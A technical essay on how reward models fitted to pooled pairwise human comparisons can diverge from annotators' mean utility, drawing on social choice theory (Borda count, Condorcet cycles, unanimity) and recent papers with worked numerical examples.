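Suppose responses A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0 and 5 for 97% of annotators, and 0, 5 and 0 for the other 3%. A beats B in 71% of their comparisons and has a higher mean utility, 0.97 against 0.15. But B beats C in 3.6% of their comparisons, and A beats C in only 3.2%. If nearly all comparisons involve C, the fitted shared utility is higher for B than for A.

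In this example, C has to make up more than 98% of the draws. A developer who compares every response with one fixed baseline creates this kind of imbalance by design, and less extreme imbalances are common. Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, and they warn that its ranking may be sensitive to this.

#### Is an irrelevant item really irrelevant?

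The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed that a group's ranking of two options should depend only on how its members rank those two. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the jointly fitted utility violates it whenever adding a third option, C, reverses its ranking of A and B.

In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) argues that Arrow's condition is too strict because how people rank a third option can reveal how strongly they feel about the other two. In one of Maskin's examples, 45% of voters rank x, z, y and 55% rank y, x, z. The Borda count puts x first. If the 45% move z to the bottom, y comes first, although no voter has changed their mind about x and y.

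In the first case, 45% of voters place z between x and y, which suggests that these voters see a big difference between x and y. If three utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the highest and lowest differ by 0.5 on average, and neighbours differ by 0.25. Maskin shows that the average gap between highest and lowest is also larger than that between neighbours for any other distribution that treats the three options alike. He proposes letting the group's ranking of two options also depend on how many options each person places between them. With this change and a few widely accepted conditions, such as treating all voters equally, the Borda count is the only possible rule.

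The argument works if we know nothing about the options in advance. That is a reasonable assumption when designing an election, but a poor one for responses sampled from a language model. In the paraphrase example, 40% of annotators rank B, C, A, which shows only that they prefer both B and its paraphrase C to A. Under Maskin's reasoning, C's position between B and A would also indicate a strong preference for B over A, but C is there only because the language model happened to write two versions of B.

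### What happens to strong preferences

Like the items in between, the consistency of people's choices can indicate how strongly they feel. If each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a strong preference chooses their favourite more consistently, and the pooled win rate retains part of this information.

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer B to A by 1, and 20% prefer A to B by 5. The mean utility gap favours A by $0.2 \times 5 - 0.8 \times 1 = 0.2$. The pooled win rate of B is

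$$0.8\,\sigma(1) + 0.2\,\sigma(-5) = 0.585 + 0.001 = 0.586$$

so the fit favours B by $\ln(0.586/0.414)$, about 0.35. Now divide everyone's gaps by ten. The mean gap is 0.02 in favour of A, and this time the fitted gap is almost the same.

| 80% prefer B by | 20% prefer A by | Mean gap | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | A by 0.02 | A by 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 1 | A by 0.04 | A by 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | A by 0.10 | B by 0.05 |
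| 1 | 5 | A by 0.20 | B by 0.35 |
| 2 | 10 | A by 0.40 | B by 0.87 |

The minority cares five times as much as the majority in every row. The result changes because the logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, where $\sigma(z) \approx \tfrac12 + z/4$, and nearly flat further out. On the straight part, averaging people's choice probabilities is nearly the same as averaging their utility gaps, so the fit agrees with mean utility. On the flat part, a stronger preference hardly changes the probability. Someone who prefers A by 5 chooses it 99.3% of the time, so caring ten times as much could add at most 0.7 percentage points.

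In the fourth row, each member of the majority moves the probability 23 points away from an even split, close to the 25 points that the straight line would give. Each member of the minority moves it 49 points, while the straight line would give 125, so the curve removes more than half of the minority's influence.

Gölz and colleagues measure how much the curve bends by dividing its slope at zero by its average slope from zero to the largest utility gap any annotator has. This ratio is 1.08 when the largest gap is 1 and 2.5 when it is 5. For larger gaps, it is roughly half the gap. They use the ratio to bound how much average utility a voting rule can lose.

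They also describe a population in which the loss is invisible. With gaps chosen to match the example above, 4.8% of annotators prefer A by 5 and everyone else prefers B by 0.1. The win rate is exactly 50%, so the fit treats A and B as equally good. But the mean utility favours A, because the minority contributes 0.24 in favour of A and the majority contributes only 0.10 in favour of B.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives a useful approximation. If $\bar z$ is the mean gap and $V$ is the variance of people's gaps, then

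$$\text{pooled win rate} \approx \sigma(\bar z) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar z)\,V$$

The second derivative $\sigma''$ is negative when $\bar z$ is positive, so disagreement pulls the win rate back towards an even split. In the 80/20 example, the mean gap is 0.2 and the variance is 5.76. The mean alone would give A a win rate of 55%, and the correction lowers this to 48%. The true win rate is 41%, so the correction is in the right direction but too small for gaps this large. Anonymous comparisons don't reveal $V$, so a developer can't simply apply the correction to existing data.

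Dividing every gap by ten has the same effect on the data as making every annotator ten times noisier. So noisier annotators can make the fit agree better with mean utility, because when nobody is close to certain, people with stronger preferences still affect the win rate more. Adding noise for this purpose is impractical, though. In the first row of the table, A's win rate is only 50.45%, and it would take about 49,000 independent labels for A's lead to reach two standard errors.

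### When the fit agrees with mean utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues ask when the fitted order matches the order of mean utilities. In their model, annotators always choose the item they value more. Any randomness in someone's judgement goes into the hidden context $z$ along with their identity. Write $u(a, z)$ for the utility of item $a$ in context $z$, $\bar u(a)$ for its mean over all contexts, and

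$$\varepsilon(a) = u(a, z) - \bar u(a)$$

for what is left over. They prove that the orders agree if the leftovers are independent and identically distributed across items, and if the difference between two leftovers has some probability of falling arbitrarily close to zero on either side.

Suppose $a$ has a higher mean than $b$. Opinions of $a$ are spread in the same way as opinions of $b$, but around a higher centre. So $a$ is at least as likely as $b$ to beat any third item, and it wins more than half of its comparisons with $b$, which means its Borda score is higher.

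This condition requires people to disagree equally about every item, so it fails if some responses are divisive and others are bland. It also requires each person's opinion of one item to be independent of their opinion of another, so it fails if some people simply like long responses. The 80/20 example breaks the first requirement. If we set everyone's utility for B to zero, all the disagreement is about A, and it is lopsided, with many people slightly below the mean and a few far above it. Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only the order of the items. The gaps between fitted utilities still shrink as disagreement grows, because they are measured relative to how widely opinions vary.

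#### Winning every majority is not enough

It's tempting to blame the mismatch on majorities that care less than minorities. If so, the fit should be safe whenever majorities and mean utility agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a counterexample:

| Share of annotators | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
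| Mean | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B beats C 90% of the time, so the majority in every pair prefers the item with the higher mean utility. But the fit puts B about 0.15 above A, because B's average win rate against the other two items is 0.65 and A's is 0.6. B's average is higher because B beats C more often than A does. The comparisons would be the same if the 60% of annotators who value A at 10 valued it at 3.1 instead.

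#### No method can recover mean utility in general

Anonymous comparisons aren't enough to determine average utility, as a two-item example by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows. Everyone gives A a utility of 0. In one population, half the annotators give B a utility of 3 and half give it −1, so B has a mean of 1. In another, half give B a utility of 1 and half give it −3, so B has a mean of −1. In both populations, half the annotators prefer A and half prefer B. Any method that turns comparisons into one utility must therefore rank A and B the same way for both populations, and that ranking will be wrong about average utility for at least one of them.

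Random choices carry some information about the strength of preferences, but not enough to determine which option has the higher mean utility. In the 80/20 example, B wins 58.6% of comparisons, but A has the higher mean. If everyone preferred B by 0.35, B would win just as often and would also have the higher mean. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that this ambiguity disappears only if choice probabilities are a straight-line function of utility gaps.

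Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if annotators instead report numerical utilities and the developer fits one number per item by least squares, the result is the mean utility. So the loss comes from asking for comparisons rather than from merging people's answers itself.

### The Borda score as an average percentile

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a formula that puts the Borda score and mean utility side by side. Let $F_z(x)$ be the share of items whose utility is below $x$ in context $z$, counting ties (including an item's tie with itself) as half. Then

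$$\text{average win rate of } a = \mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big], \qquad \text{mean utility of } a = \mathbb{E}_z\big[u(a,z)\big]$$

Here the average win rate includes the imaginary comparison of $a$ with itself, which doesn't affect the order. $F_z(u(a,z))$ is the item's percentile in each annotator's own ranking. The Borda score therefore averages people's percentiles, whereas mean utility averages their utilities.

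If an annotator's utilities follow a bell curve, percentiles change quickly in the middle and slowly at the ends. Moving an item from average to one standard deviation above average raises it from the 50th percentile to the 84th, while moving it from two standard deviations above to three raises it only from the 98th to just under the 100th. Differences among excellent items, or among terrible ones, therefore matter little. The same happens, with a smoother curve, when annotators choose at random according to Bradley–Terry, because each annotator's contribution is then the average of $\sigma(u_a - u_b)$ over the opponents.

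#### The simulated test

To check the theory, Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated items numbered from 0 to 1. An item $a$ below 0.8 always has utility $a$. An item above 0.8 has utility $2a$ or zero, depending on a hidden fair coin toss. The mean utility is $a$ in both ranges, so the item at 1 has the highest mean utility.

The average win rate, by contrast, equals $a + 0.1$ when $a$ is below 0.8 but only $a/2 + 0.05$ above it, so it drops from 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8. A utility fitted by ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda score and departed from the mean. A system that maximised this utility would choose an item with $a$ just below 0.8, which has about a fifth less mean utility than the best available item. The paper proposes fitting a distribution of utilities to each item so that developers can spot the divisive ones.

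This simulation is an easy test of the theorem because it has one simple feature and the researchers could generate as much data as they wanted. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* reports a more realistic test, which used real prompts and chatbot responses but simulated three types of user, who liked long, short and medium-length text. A randomly chosen type labeled each comparison. A reward model based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as mean utility. Training it only on labels that all three types agreed on, which in theory removes the bias, raised the figure to 93.9%. Hiding the user's type therefore seems to have lowered agreement with mean utility by about 4 percentage points. This loss is modest, but a developer can't assume that real disagreements are as simple as a preference for length.

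#### Small errors in the gaps can matter more than the order

The same paper has an example about summaries that also shows what happens to the gaps:

| Type of annotator | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The three types are equally common. Medium summaries have the lowest mean utility but the highest fitted utility, a pattern the paper calls "mediocrity promotion". The fit puts them only about 0.013 ahead, but by mean utility, long and short summaries should each be 0.33 ahead of them. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal starting probabilities, a language model trained on mean utility would write a long summary 28 times as often as a medium one. A model trained on the fitted utility would write medium summaries slightly more often than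 long ones.

### Is muting extreme preferences a fault or a safeguard?

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the fault with an imaginary chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The information is a small nuisance to them, but it could determine whether a poorer student can afford to go. Training on comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave it out. This is a concrete version of the 80/20 example, and the outcome seems clearly wrong.

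They do not conclude that strong preferences should always prevail, and warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". If a small group badly wants a chatbot to insult another group, a cap on the small group's influence seems good. Comparisons provide such a cap because each label counts for at most one win, whereas one person who reports an enormous number can outweigh everyone else in a mean of reported scores.

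Maskin also argues that if a rule uses people's reported intensities, they have a reason to exaggerate even when there are only two options, whereas they gain nothing by lying in a vote between the two. Comparisons lose this advantage when there are three or more items. In the example where 60% of annotators rank A, B, C, some of them could pretend to prefer C to B. This would lower B's average win rate, and A would take first place once more than a fifth of all annotators did it. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count rewards this kind of misreporting. Paid annotators may have little reason to misreport, but users who rate a public chatbot might have one.

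Treating mean utility as the ideal also has a problem. In the Bradley–Terry model, preferring A by 5 means choosing it 99.3% of the time, but someone can be that consistent without caring much. A careful reader might always choose the response without a spelling mistake while regarding the difference as trivial. In the notation used earlier, an annotator's choices reveal only the product of their reliability parameter and their utility gap, so averaging these products would give extra influence to predictable people. When the fit shrinks a large gap, that gap may reflect an urgent need or only a consistent preference about something trivial, and we can't tell which from the comparisons.

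The case for the safeguard is therefore strongest when a developer has no other evidence about what is at stake. But in the college chatbot example, anyone who knows how students pay for college can see that the grant matters more to some students than to others. The developer doesn't have to learn this from comparisons and shouldn't expect comparisons to show it.

Some people defend the Borda count because it favours compromise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes it as rewarding broad acceptance over strong support, and reports the standard criticism that it helps bland options beat distinctive ones. Whether that is good depends on the task. Most people may need bland advice about a medical symptom, but a bland poem is probably not worth reading.

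Pooled comparisons also don't reliably identify a compromise. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B. A is the obvious compromise, since it's nobody's last choice. Now suppose they rank them A, B, C and C, B, A, which makes B the compromise. In both cases, the annotators split one to one on every pair, so the fit gives all three responses the same utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues use these rankings to prove that, among rules that award points for each position in a ranking, only the Borda count can be calculated from pooled win rates. A developer who wanted to give second place more or fewer points than Borda does would need to know which comparisons came from the same person.

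## When can no single utility fit the combined data?

Three annotators can produce pooled win rates that no set of utilities reproduces. If two annotators cancel each other out on every pair, equal utilities reproduce the pooled win rates exactly, even though equal utilities describe neither annotator.

### How consistent annotators produce a cycle

Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. Every ordering of the responses contradicts at least one majority.

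Under the Bradley–Terry model, the utility gap between two items equals the log-odds of the win rate, $\ln\big(p_{ab}/(1-p_{ab})\big)$. The gaps cancel round the cycle:

$$(u_A-u_B)+(u_B-u_C)+(u_C-u_A)=0$$

The observed win rates around the cycle are all 2/3, so each log-odds is $\ln 2$ and the three add up to $3\ln 2$, about 2.08. No utilities can match all three rates.

If annotators compare every pair equally often, each response wins half its comparisons, so the best fit gives all three the same utility and predicts 1/2 for every pair. The cost is

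$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tfrac23 \,\big\|\, \tfrac12\big) = \tfrac23\ln\tfrac43+\tfrac13\ln\tfrac23 \approx 0.057$$

nats per comparison, where a nat is the unit of log-likelihood when the logarithms are natural. A model that knew the win rates would have an average loss of 0.637, and the fitted utility has 0.693. More labels would make the estimate of 2/3 more precise, but they wouldn't close this gap.

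Equal utilities are a sensible answer here, since nothing favours one response over the others. But the tie depends on how often each pair is compared. If annotators compare A with B twice as often as either of the other pairs, the fit ranks A first, C second and B last, with A about 0.27 above B. This order contradicts two of the three majority preferences, and A leads only because it was compared with B more often.

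Majority voting makes the problem worse. If the developer records only the majority label for each pair, A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. The best fit still gives equal utilities, but the unavoidable loss rises from 0.057 to $\ln 2$, about twelve times as much. Each pair now fully determines its label, yet the fitted utility still gives each label a probability of 1/2.

Noise in individual answers has the opposite effect. Suppose the three annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a utility gap of 2 between neighbouring responses in their rankings. The win rates round the cycle fall from 67% to 59%, and the loss falls to 0.017. With a gap of 1, the win rates are 53% and the loss is 0.0015. As the gap shrinks, the pooled win rates get closer to those given by the annotators' average utility, which can't form a cycle.

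### The exact condition for a perfect fit

A single utility can also fail to fit the pooled data when there is no Condorcet cycle. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows that when the comparisons link all the items and no win rate is 0 or 1, some set of utilities reproduces every win rate if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of compared pairs. We have already seen why the sums must be zero. To see why this is enough, set one item's utility to zero and find any other item's utility by adding up the log-odds along a chain of comparisons between them. If every loop sums to zero, all such chains give the same answer.

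Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask for less. They require only that the utility be higher for the majority's choice in each pair, whatever the margin. If no pair is exactly tied, such a utility exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. Many datasets therefore allow a utility with the right order but none with the right probabilities:

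| A over B | B over C | A over C | Condorcet cycle | Loop sum of log-odds | Loss of best fit (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73% | 88% | No | 0 | 0 |
| 51% | 51% | 49% | Yes | 0.12 | 0.0002 |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | Yes | 2.08 | 0.057 |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | No | 3.99 | 0.134 |
| 99% | 99% | 51% | No | 9.15 | 0.307 |

*The Network HHD* (2020) uses the 51% and 99% rows to show that counting cycles is a poor way to measure inconsistency. The 99% row has no cycle, but its loss is about 1,500 times that of the 51% row.

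A better measure splits the log-odds into a part that utilities can reproduce and a cyclic part that they can't. If three items are compared equally often, the cyclic part on each pair is one third of the loop sum. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) explains that a Condorcet cycle appears only when the cyclic part outweighs the rest. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) extends the split to any number of items and separates loops of three items from longer ones. If most of the inconsistency is in the loops of three, the order of widely separated items can still be trusted, but not the order of closely ranked ones.

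Xing shows that the unavoidable loss is about one eighth of the average squared cyclic part when the log-odds are small. For the cycle with win rates of 2/3, this gives $(\ln 2)^2/8 = 0.060$, close to the exact value of 0.057.

A non-zero loop sum doesn't prove that annotators disagree. Xing's explanation is limited attention, which makes some differences harder to notice than others. Suppose everyone agrees that A is better than B and B is better than C. C has an obvious mistake that B lacks, but A's advantages take careful reading to spot. If the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 2.0 for B over C and 0.4 for A over C, the loop sum is 2.0, nearly the same as in the three-annotator cycle. The fit then puts B above A, although every annotator would rank A first after careful reading.

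### What a richer representation can fix

A reward model computes a response's utility from its representation, a list of numbers that summarises it, so responses with the same representation must get the same utility. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) work out how this constraint interacts with cycles.

Let $\tilde p_{ab}$ be the average pooled win rate over all the pairs that the representation can't tell apart from $a$ and $b$. The excess loss is the loss beyond that of a model that knows every win rate. It splits exactly into two terms:

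$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{ab}\,\|\,\tilde p_{ab})\big]}_{\text{what the representation discards}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p_{ab}\,\|\,\sigma(u_a-u_b))\big]}_{\text{what the utility fails to reconcile}}$$

The split is exact because the reward model makes the same prediction for all pairs that its representation merges, so the second term depends only on their average win rate.

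In the three-annotator cycle, suppose the representation doesn't distinguish A from C. B loses to A two times in three and beats C two times in three, so B's win rate against the merged pair is 1/2. The win rate of A against C also becomes 1/2, because the two have the same representation.

| Representation | Discarded | Not reconciled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges A and C | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
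| Separates all three | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The richer representation removes the first kind of loss but exposes a cycle that no utility can fit, and the total loss stays the same. If the training loss levels off in a case like this, using a larger network won't lower it.

#### The lower bound

Dong and colleagues also derive a minimum for the second term from the loop sums. Take three different responses whose log-odds, calculated from $\tilde p$, sum to $C$ round the loop. The fitted gaps sum to zero, so the errors in the three log-odds must sum to $C$. Their squares are smallest in total when each error is $C/3$. The loss on a pair is at least $\kappa/2$ times the squared error, where $\kappa$ is the smallest value of $\tilde p(1-\tilde p)$ among the three pairs. Averaging over randomly chosen sets of three gives

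$$\text{second term} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{18}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\kappa\, C^2\big]$$

For the three-annotator cycle, $\kappa = 2/9$ and $C = 3\ln 2$, so the bound is 0.053, just below the true 0.057.

The proof assumes that the reward model never predicts a more lopsided win rate than $\tilde p$. The paper calls this a mild condition, but ordinary fits can violate it. In the earlier table's row with win rates of 90%, 90% and 60%, the best fit predicts that A beats C 82% of the time, although the observed rate is 60%.

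#### Does more detail make the fit worse?

If a representation gives every response the same summary, every $\tilde p$ equals 1/2, so there are no visible cycles and the second term can be zero. As the representation becomes more detailed, the first term can only shrink. The second term often grows, but it doesn't have to. Dong and colleagues prove that a lower bound on the frequency of visible cycles can't fall, but they note that the frequency itself might fall.

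They tested this on simulated data and three real datasets: Jester (people's ratings of jokes, which they converted into comparisons), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot conversations). They summarised each item with a pretrained text encoder and varied how much of that summary the utility could use. When it could use more, the first term fell and the second rose. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't give numbers for the size of each term, so they are better evidence of the direction of the changes than of how much a developer could lose.

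The paper also reports that the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. If each richer representation keeps everything in the simpler one, the lowest achievable total can only fall or stay the same as detail increases, because the utility need not depend on the extra detail. Any rise must have another cause, such as gradient descent that stops short of the optimum. In the tests of direct preference optimisation, the researchers kept the language model fixed and averaged its implied utilities within each group of merged responses, so they did not refit the utilities at each level of detail. Needlessly detailed representations are still worth avoiding because they can overfit when labels are scarce.

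Dong and colleagues also consider repeated rounds in which the developer retrains the reward model and shifts the language model towards responses with high utility. They prove that this process need not reduce either term, and that it stabilizes only when all remaining responses have the same utility. In ten simulated rounds, the total excess loss rose. Each round in their model multiplies a response's probability by a factor that grows with its utility, with no penalty for moving away from the original language model. But standard training includes such a penalty and can stabilize before the utilities become equal.

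### How common are cycles?

Liu and colleagues prove that Condorcet cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. Dong and colleagues describe this as a result about a growing pool of annotators, but it is the number of responses, $n$, that increases in the theorem. With three or more annotators,

$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$.

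In the simplest case, three annotators each rank three responses at random, and 12 of the 216 possible combinations (about 5.6%) produce a cycle. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate groups of three, so the chance of a cycle is at least $1-(17/18)^{10}$, or 44%. With 300 responses, it is above 99.6%.

The theorem assumes that each annotator strictly ranks all the responses, and that these rankings are independent random draws. In one version, every ranking is equally likely. The other uses the Luce model, which builds a ranking from the top down by repeatedly picking one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between fixed limits as the list grows, so no response can become overwhelmingly better than the rest.

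These assumptions make the result much less damaging to reward models than it first appears. In the Luce model, the chance that someone ranks $a$ above $b$ is $\lambda_a/(\lambda_a+\lambda_b)$, where $\lambda$ is a response's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model with $u = \ln\lambda$, so one utility fits the whole population perfectly. The cycles arise because a few annotators are an imperfect sample of that population. For a fixed list of responses with different weights, adding annotators makes the cycles disappear. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) describes the same effect for voters drawn from a bell-shaped distribution of opinions, and reports that real-world cycles are much more common in small groups of voters.

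The theorem also requires only one cyclic set of three responses, and 300 responses contain about 4.5 million sets of three. The loss from fitting one utility depends on how many of these sets are cyclic and how large their loop sums are. Liu and colleagues come closer to measuring how common cycles are. For three responses, they report that about 6% of all the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings produce a cycle. But that figure treats every division as equally likely, which isn't true of real populations.

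#### Rates in real data

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had two panels of five professional designers compare images from four text-to-image models. The panels used nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each criterion. The researchers turned each designer's comparisons into a ranking. No designer's own comparisons contained a cycle, so a cycle in a panel's majority preferences could come only from combining designers. Small panels can produce such cycles by chance. If five people rank four images at random, the majority preferences contain a cycle about 21% of the time. The researchers therefore compared the designers' rankings with random ones, using the presence of cycles and two measures of agreement. On every criterion, at least two of these three tests ruled out random ranking, although the designers agreed only moderately.

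*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found that 86% of the elections it analysed had a candidate who beat every other candidate by a majority, but only 37% of those based on rankings of cities did. These figures are only indirect evidence about cycles, because a tie can also prevent any candidate from beating all the others, and an election with a clear winner can still have a cycle among the losers.

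The most direct evidence for language models comes from Xing's analysis of 57,477 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Xing removed ties (31% of the data) and kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and exceed 3.5% only one time in twenty, so the result is statistically significant ($p = 0.008$).

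The misfit is small, however. Allowing for noise, Xing estimates that using a single utility loses 0.0013 bits per comparison (about 0.0009 nats), roughly a sixtieth of the loss in the three-annotator cycle. The evidence is also weaker if ties count as half a win for each side ($p = 0.06$). The excess was largest for coding prompts and absent for mathematical ones, but there were too few votes to be confident about differences between subjects.

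These results support using a single utility to summarise average performance on a leaderboard, but they don't show how well one works for individual responses. A Chatbot Arena win rate averages over many prompts and people, which could hide cycles among the responses to a particular prompt. Averaging could also create cycles that no prompt has by itself, for instance if one model is best at code, another at poetry and another at medical advice.

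### How to check a fit

When annotators have compared the same pairs many times, a developer can test a single utility directly. It is no use checking whether each item won as often as the fit predicts, because maximum likelihood guarantees that it did. The check has to be made pair by pair, with the standardised residual

$$z_{ab} = \frac{w_{ab}-n_{ab}\,\hat p_{ab}}{\sqrt{n_{ab}\,\hat p_{ab}(1-\hat p_{ab})}}$$

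where $\hat p_{ab}$ is the fitted probability that $a$ beats $b$. Values beyond about 2 in either direction deserve a look, although with many pairs a few will occur by chance. In the three-annotator cycle, 100 comparisons per pair would give about 67 wins where the fit expects 50, a residual of 3.4.

Loop sums show which items are involved in the inconsistency. The variance of an observed log-odds is about $1/\big(n_{ab}\,p_{ab}(1-p_{ab})\big)$, and the variance of a loop sum is the sum of these variances over its pairs. With 100 comparisons per pair, the loop sum of 2.08 has a standard error of 0.37, so the cycle is clearly real. With ten per pair, the standard error is 1.16 and the same sum could easily be noise. If one item won every comparison in a pair, the pair's observed log-odds are infinite. Xing avoids this by adding half a win to each side.

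An overall test compares the fit with a model that is free to give every pair its own win rate. The free model always fits at least as well, so the question is whether the improvement is larger than noise would produce. The usual statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood. If a single utility is correct and there are enough data, its average is about

$$\text{number of pairs} - \text{number of items} + 1$$

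which is also the number of independent loops. For the three-annotator cycle with 300 comparisons, the statistic would be about 34, against an expected value of 1. In the Chatbot Arena data it was 70.6, against an expected 43. Xing also simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the fitted model, with the same number of votes per pair as the real data, and compared the real misfit with the simulated ones. This is safer when some pairs have few votes.

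Both versions of the test assume independent votes. If a few annotators gave most of the labels, the statistic will be too large even when a single utility is correct. The simplest fix is to resample whole annotators rather than individual votes.

The combined data can pass the test even when annotators disagree, because opposite preferences that cancel out make every loop sum zero. The data also pass when there are no loops to check, for example if one group labels only A against B and another labels only B against C.

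Reward-model data usually can't show whether preferences are cyclic, because most responses appear in only one comparison. To test for cycles, a developer has to sample some prompts, generate at least three responses to each, and have many annotators compare every pair. The developer can also train a second network that reads both responses together and predicts the win rate without computing a utility for either, as some game-based training methods that accept cycles do. If this network predicts held-out comparisons clearly better than the reward model, the reason may be cyclic preferences, or the network may just be better at reading the responses. The developer would still need the repeated comparisons to tell which.

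## Does the shared utility respect unanimity, majorities and average welfare?

Even when no utility can reproduce every win rate, a fitted one could still meet weaker conditions. If every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response should get the higher utility, which economists call Pareto optimality. If the majority preferences on all pairs form a single ranking, a developer might expect the utilities to follow it, a condition called pairwise majority consistency. And a language model trained on the utilities should produce responses that people value, on average, nearly as much as the best available.

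### When everyone agrees

The shared utility respects unanimity if each item has its own utility, each annotator ranks the items consistently, and annotators compare all pairs equally often. Suppose everyone prefers $a$ to $b$. Anyone who prefers $b$ to a third item $c$ must also prefer $a$ to $c$, so $a$ wins at least as often as $b$ against every other item. It also wins every comparison with $b$. So $a$ has a higher Borda score than $b$, and therefore a higher fitted utility.

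The shared utility can contradict a unanimous preference if annotators compare some pairs much more often than others. Suppose one annotator ranks four responses C, A, B, D from best to worst, another ranks them D, C, A, B, and a third ranks them A, B, D, C. All three prefer A to B. But two of the three prefer C to A, two prefer D to C, and two prefer B to D. If nearly all the comparisons involve those last three pairs, the fit puts C above A, D above C and B above D, each time by $\ln 2$. B ends up 2.08 above A, and the model predicts that annotators will choose B over A 89% of the time.

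### How a linear reward model reverses a unanimous preference

A reward model can break unanimity even with complete data, because it computes all its utilities from the same weights. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest kind, whose utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. This corresponds to training only the last layer of a reward model. They prove that the Bradley–Terry fit can rank two responses in the opposite order from every annotator, and that other convex losses have the same problem. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that every standard voting rule avoids this mistake in an ordinary election.

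The original construction has six responses. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that four are enough. In a four-response example with two features, two annotators give the features weights of 1 and 3, and a third gives them weights of −1 and 0. The annotators compare every pair equally often and always choose the response they value more.

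| Response | Features | Utility for two annotators | Utility for the third | Fitted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.86 |
| B | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.54 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (−0.02, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.004 |

All three annotators prefer D to C, but the fitted weights are about 0.32 and 0.22, which put D slightly below C.

The cause is the disagreement about the other pairs. Two annotators prefer A to C and one prefers C to A, so the likelihood is highest when the gap between A and C is moderate, which keeps the weights small. The features of C and D are almost identical, so small weights give them almost identical utilities. The model therefore gives D about a 50% chance of beating C whichever is slightly ahead, and putting them in the right order would hardly change the likelihood. Raising that chance to 73% would require a utility gap of 1, and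 so a weight of about 100 on the second feature. A would then be about 100 above C, and each of the third annotator's labels preferring C to A would lower the log-likelihood by about 100.

Hollender and Kraiczy describe this as a limited budget for the weights. Common comparisons, and comparisons between very different responses, have the most influence on how that budget is divided. If annotators never disagreed, larger weights would not worsen the fit, and the weights could grow until even tiny unanimous differences counted. The developer can also impose a budget. Hollender and Kraiczy show that with a fixed limit on the length of the weight vector, the fit can contradict even a single, perfectly consistent annotator. A penalty on large weights, which developers often use to avoid infinite estimates, could plausibly have the same effect.

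If each response had its own utility, D's would be well above C's. Each response takes part in nine comparisons, and D wins five of its nine while C wins two.

### Do larger models or better data help?

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible utilities can fail in the same way. For utilities that are polynomials of degree $d$ in the features, they construct a bad case with $d(d+1)+2$ responses (8 for a quadratic, 112 for degree ten). The disputed responses determine the whole polynomial, so it cannot be adjusted to fit the one pair on which everyone agrees. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer and suitably bounded parameters, and conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and transformers.

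These proofs fix the size of the model first, then construct a dataset that makes it violate unanimity. For a given dataset, a large enough network could give every response its own utility, and it would then respect unanimity if annotators compared all pairs equally often. The theorems therefore don't show that any particular large reward model gets unanimous preferences wrong. They also concern pairs of responses with almost identical features, and training the whole network can change the features so that such differences are easier to detect.

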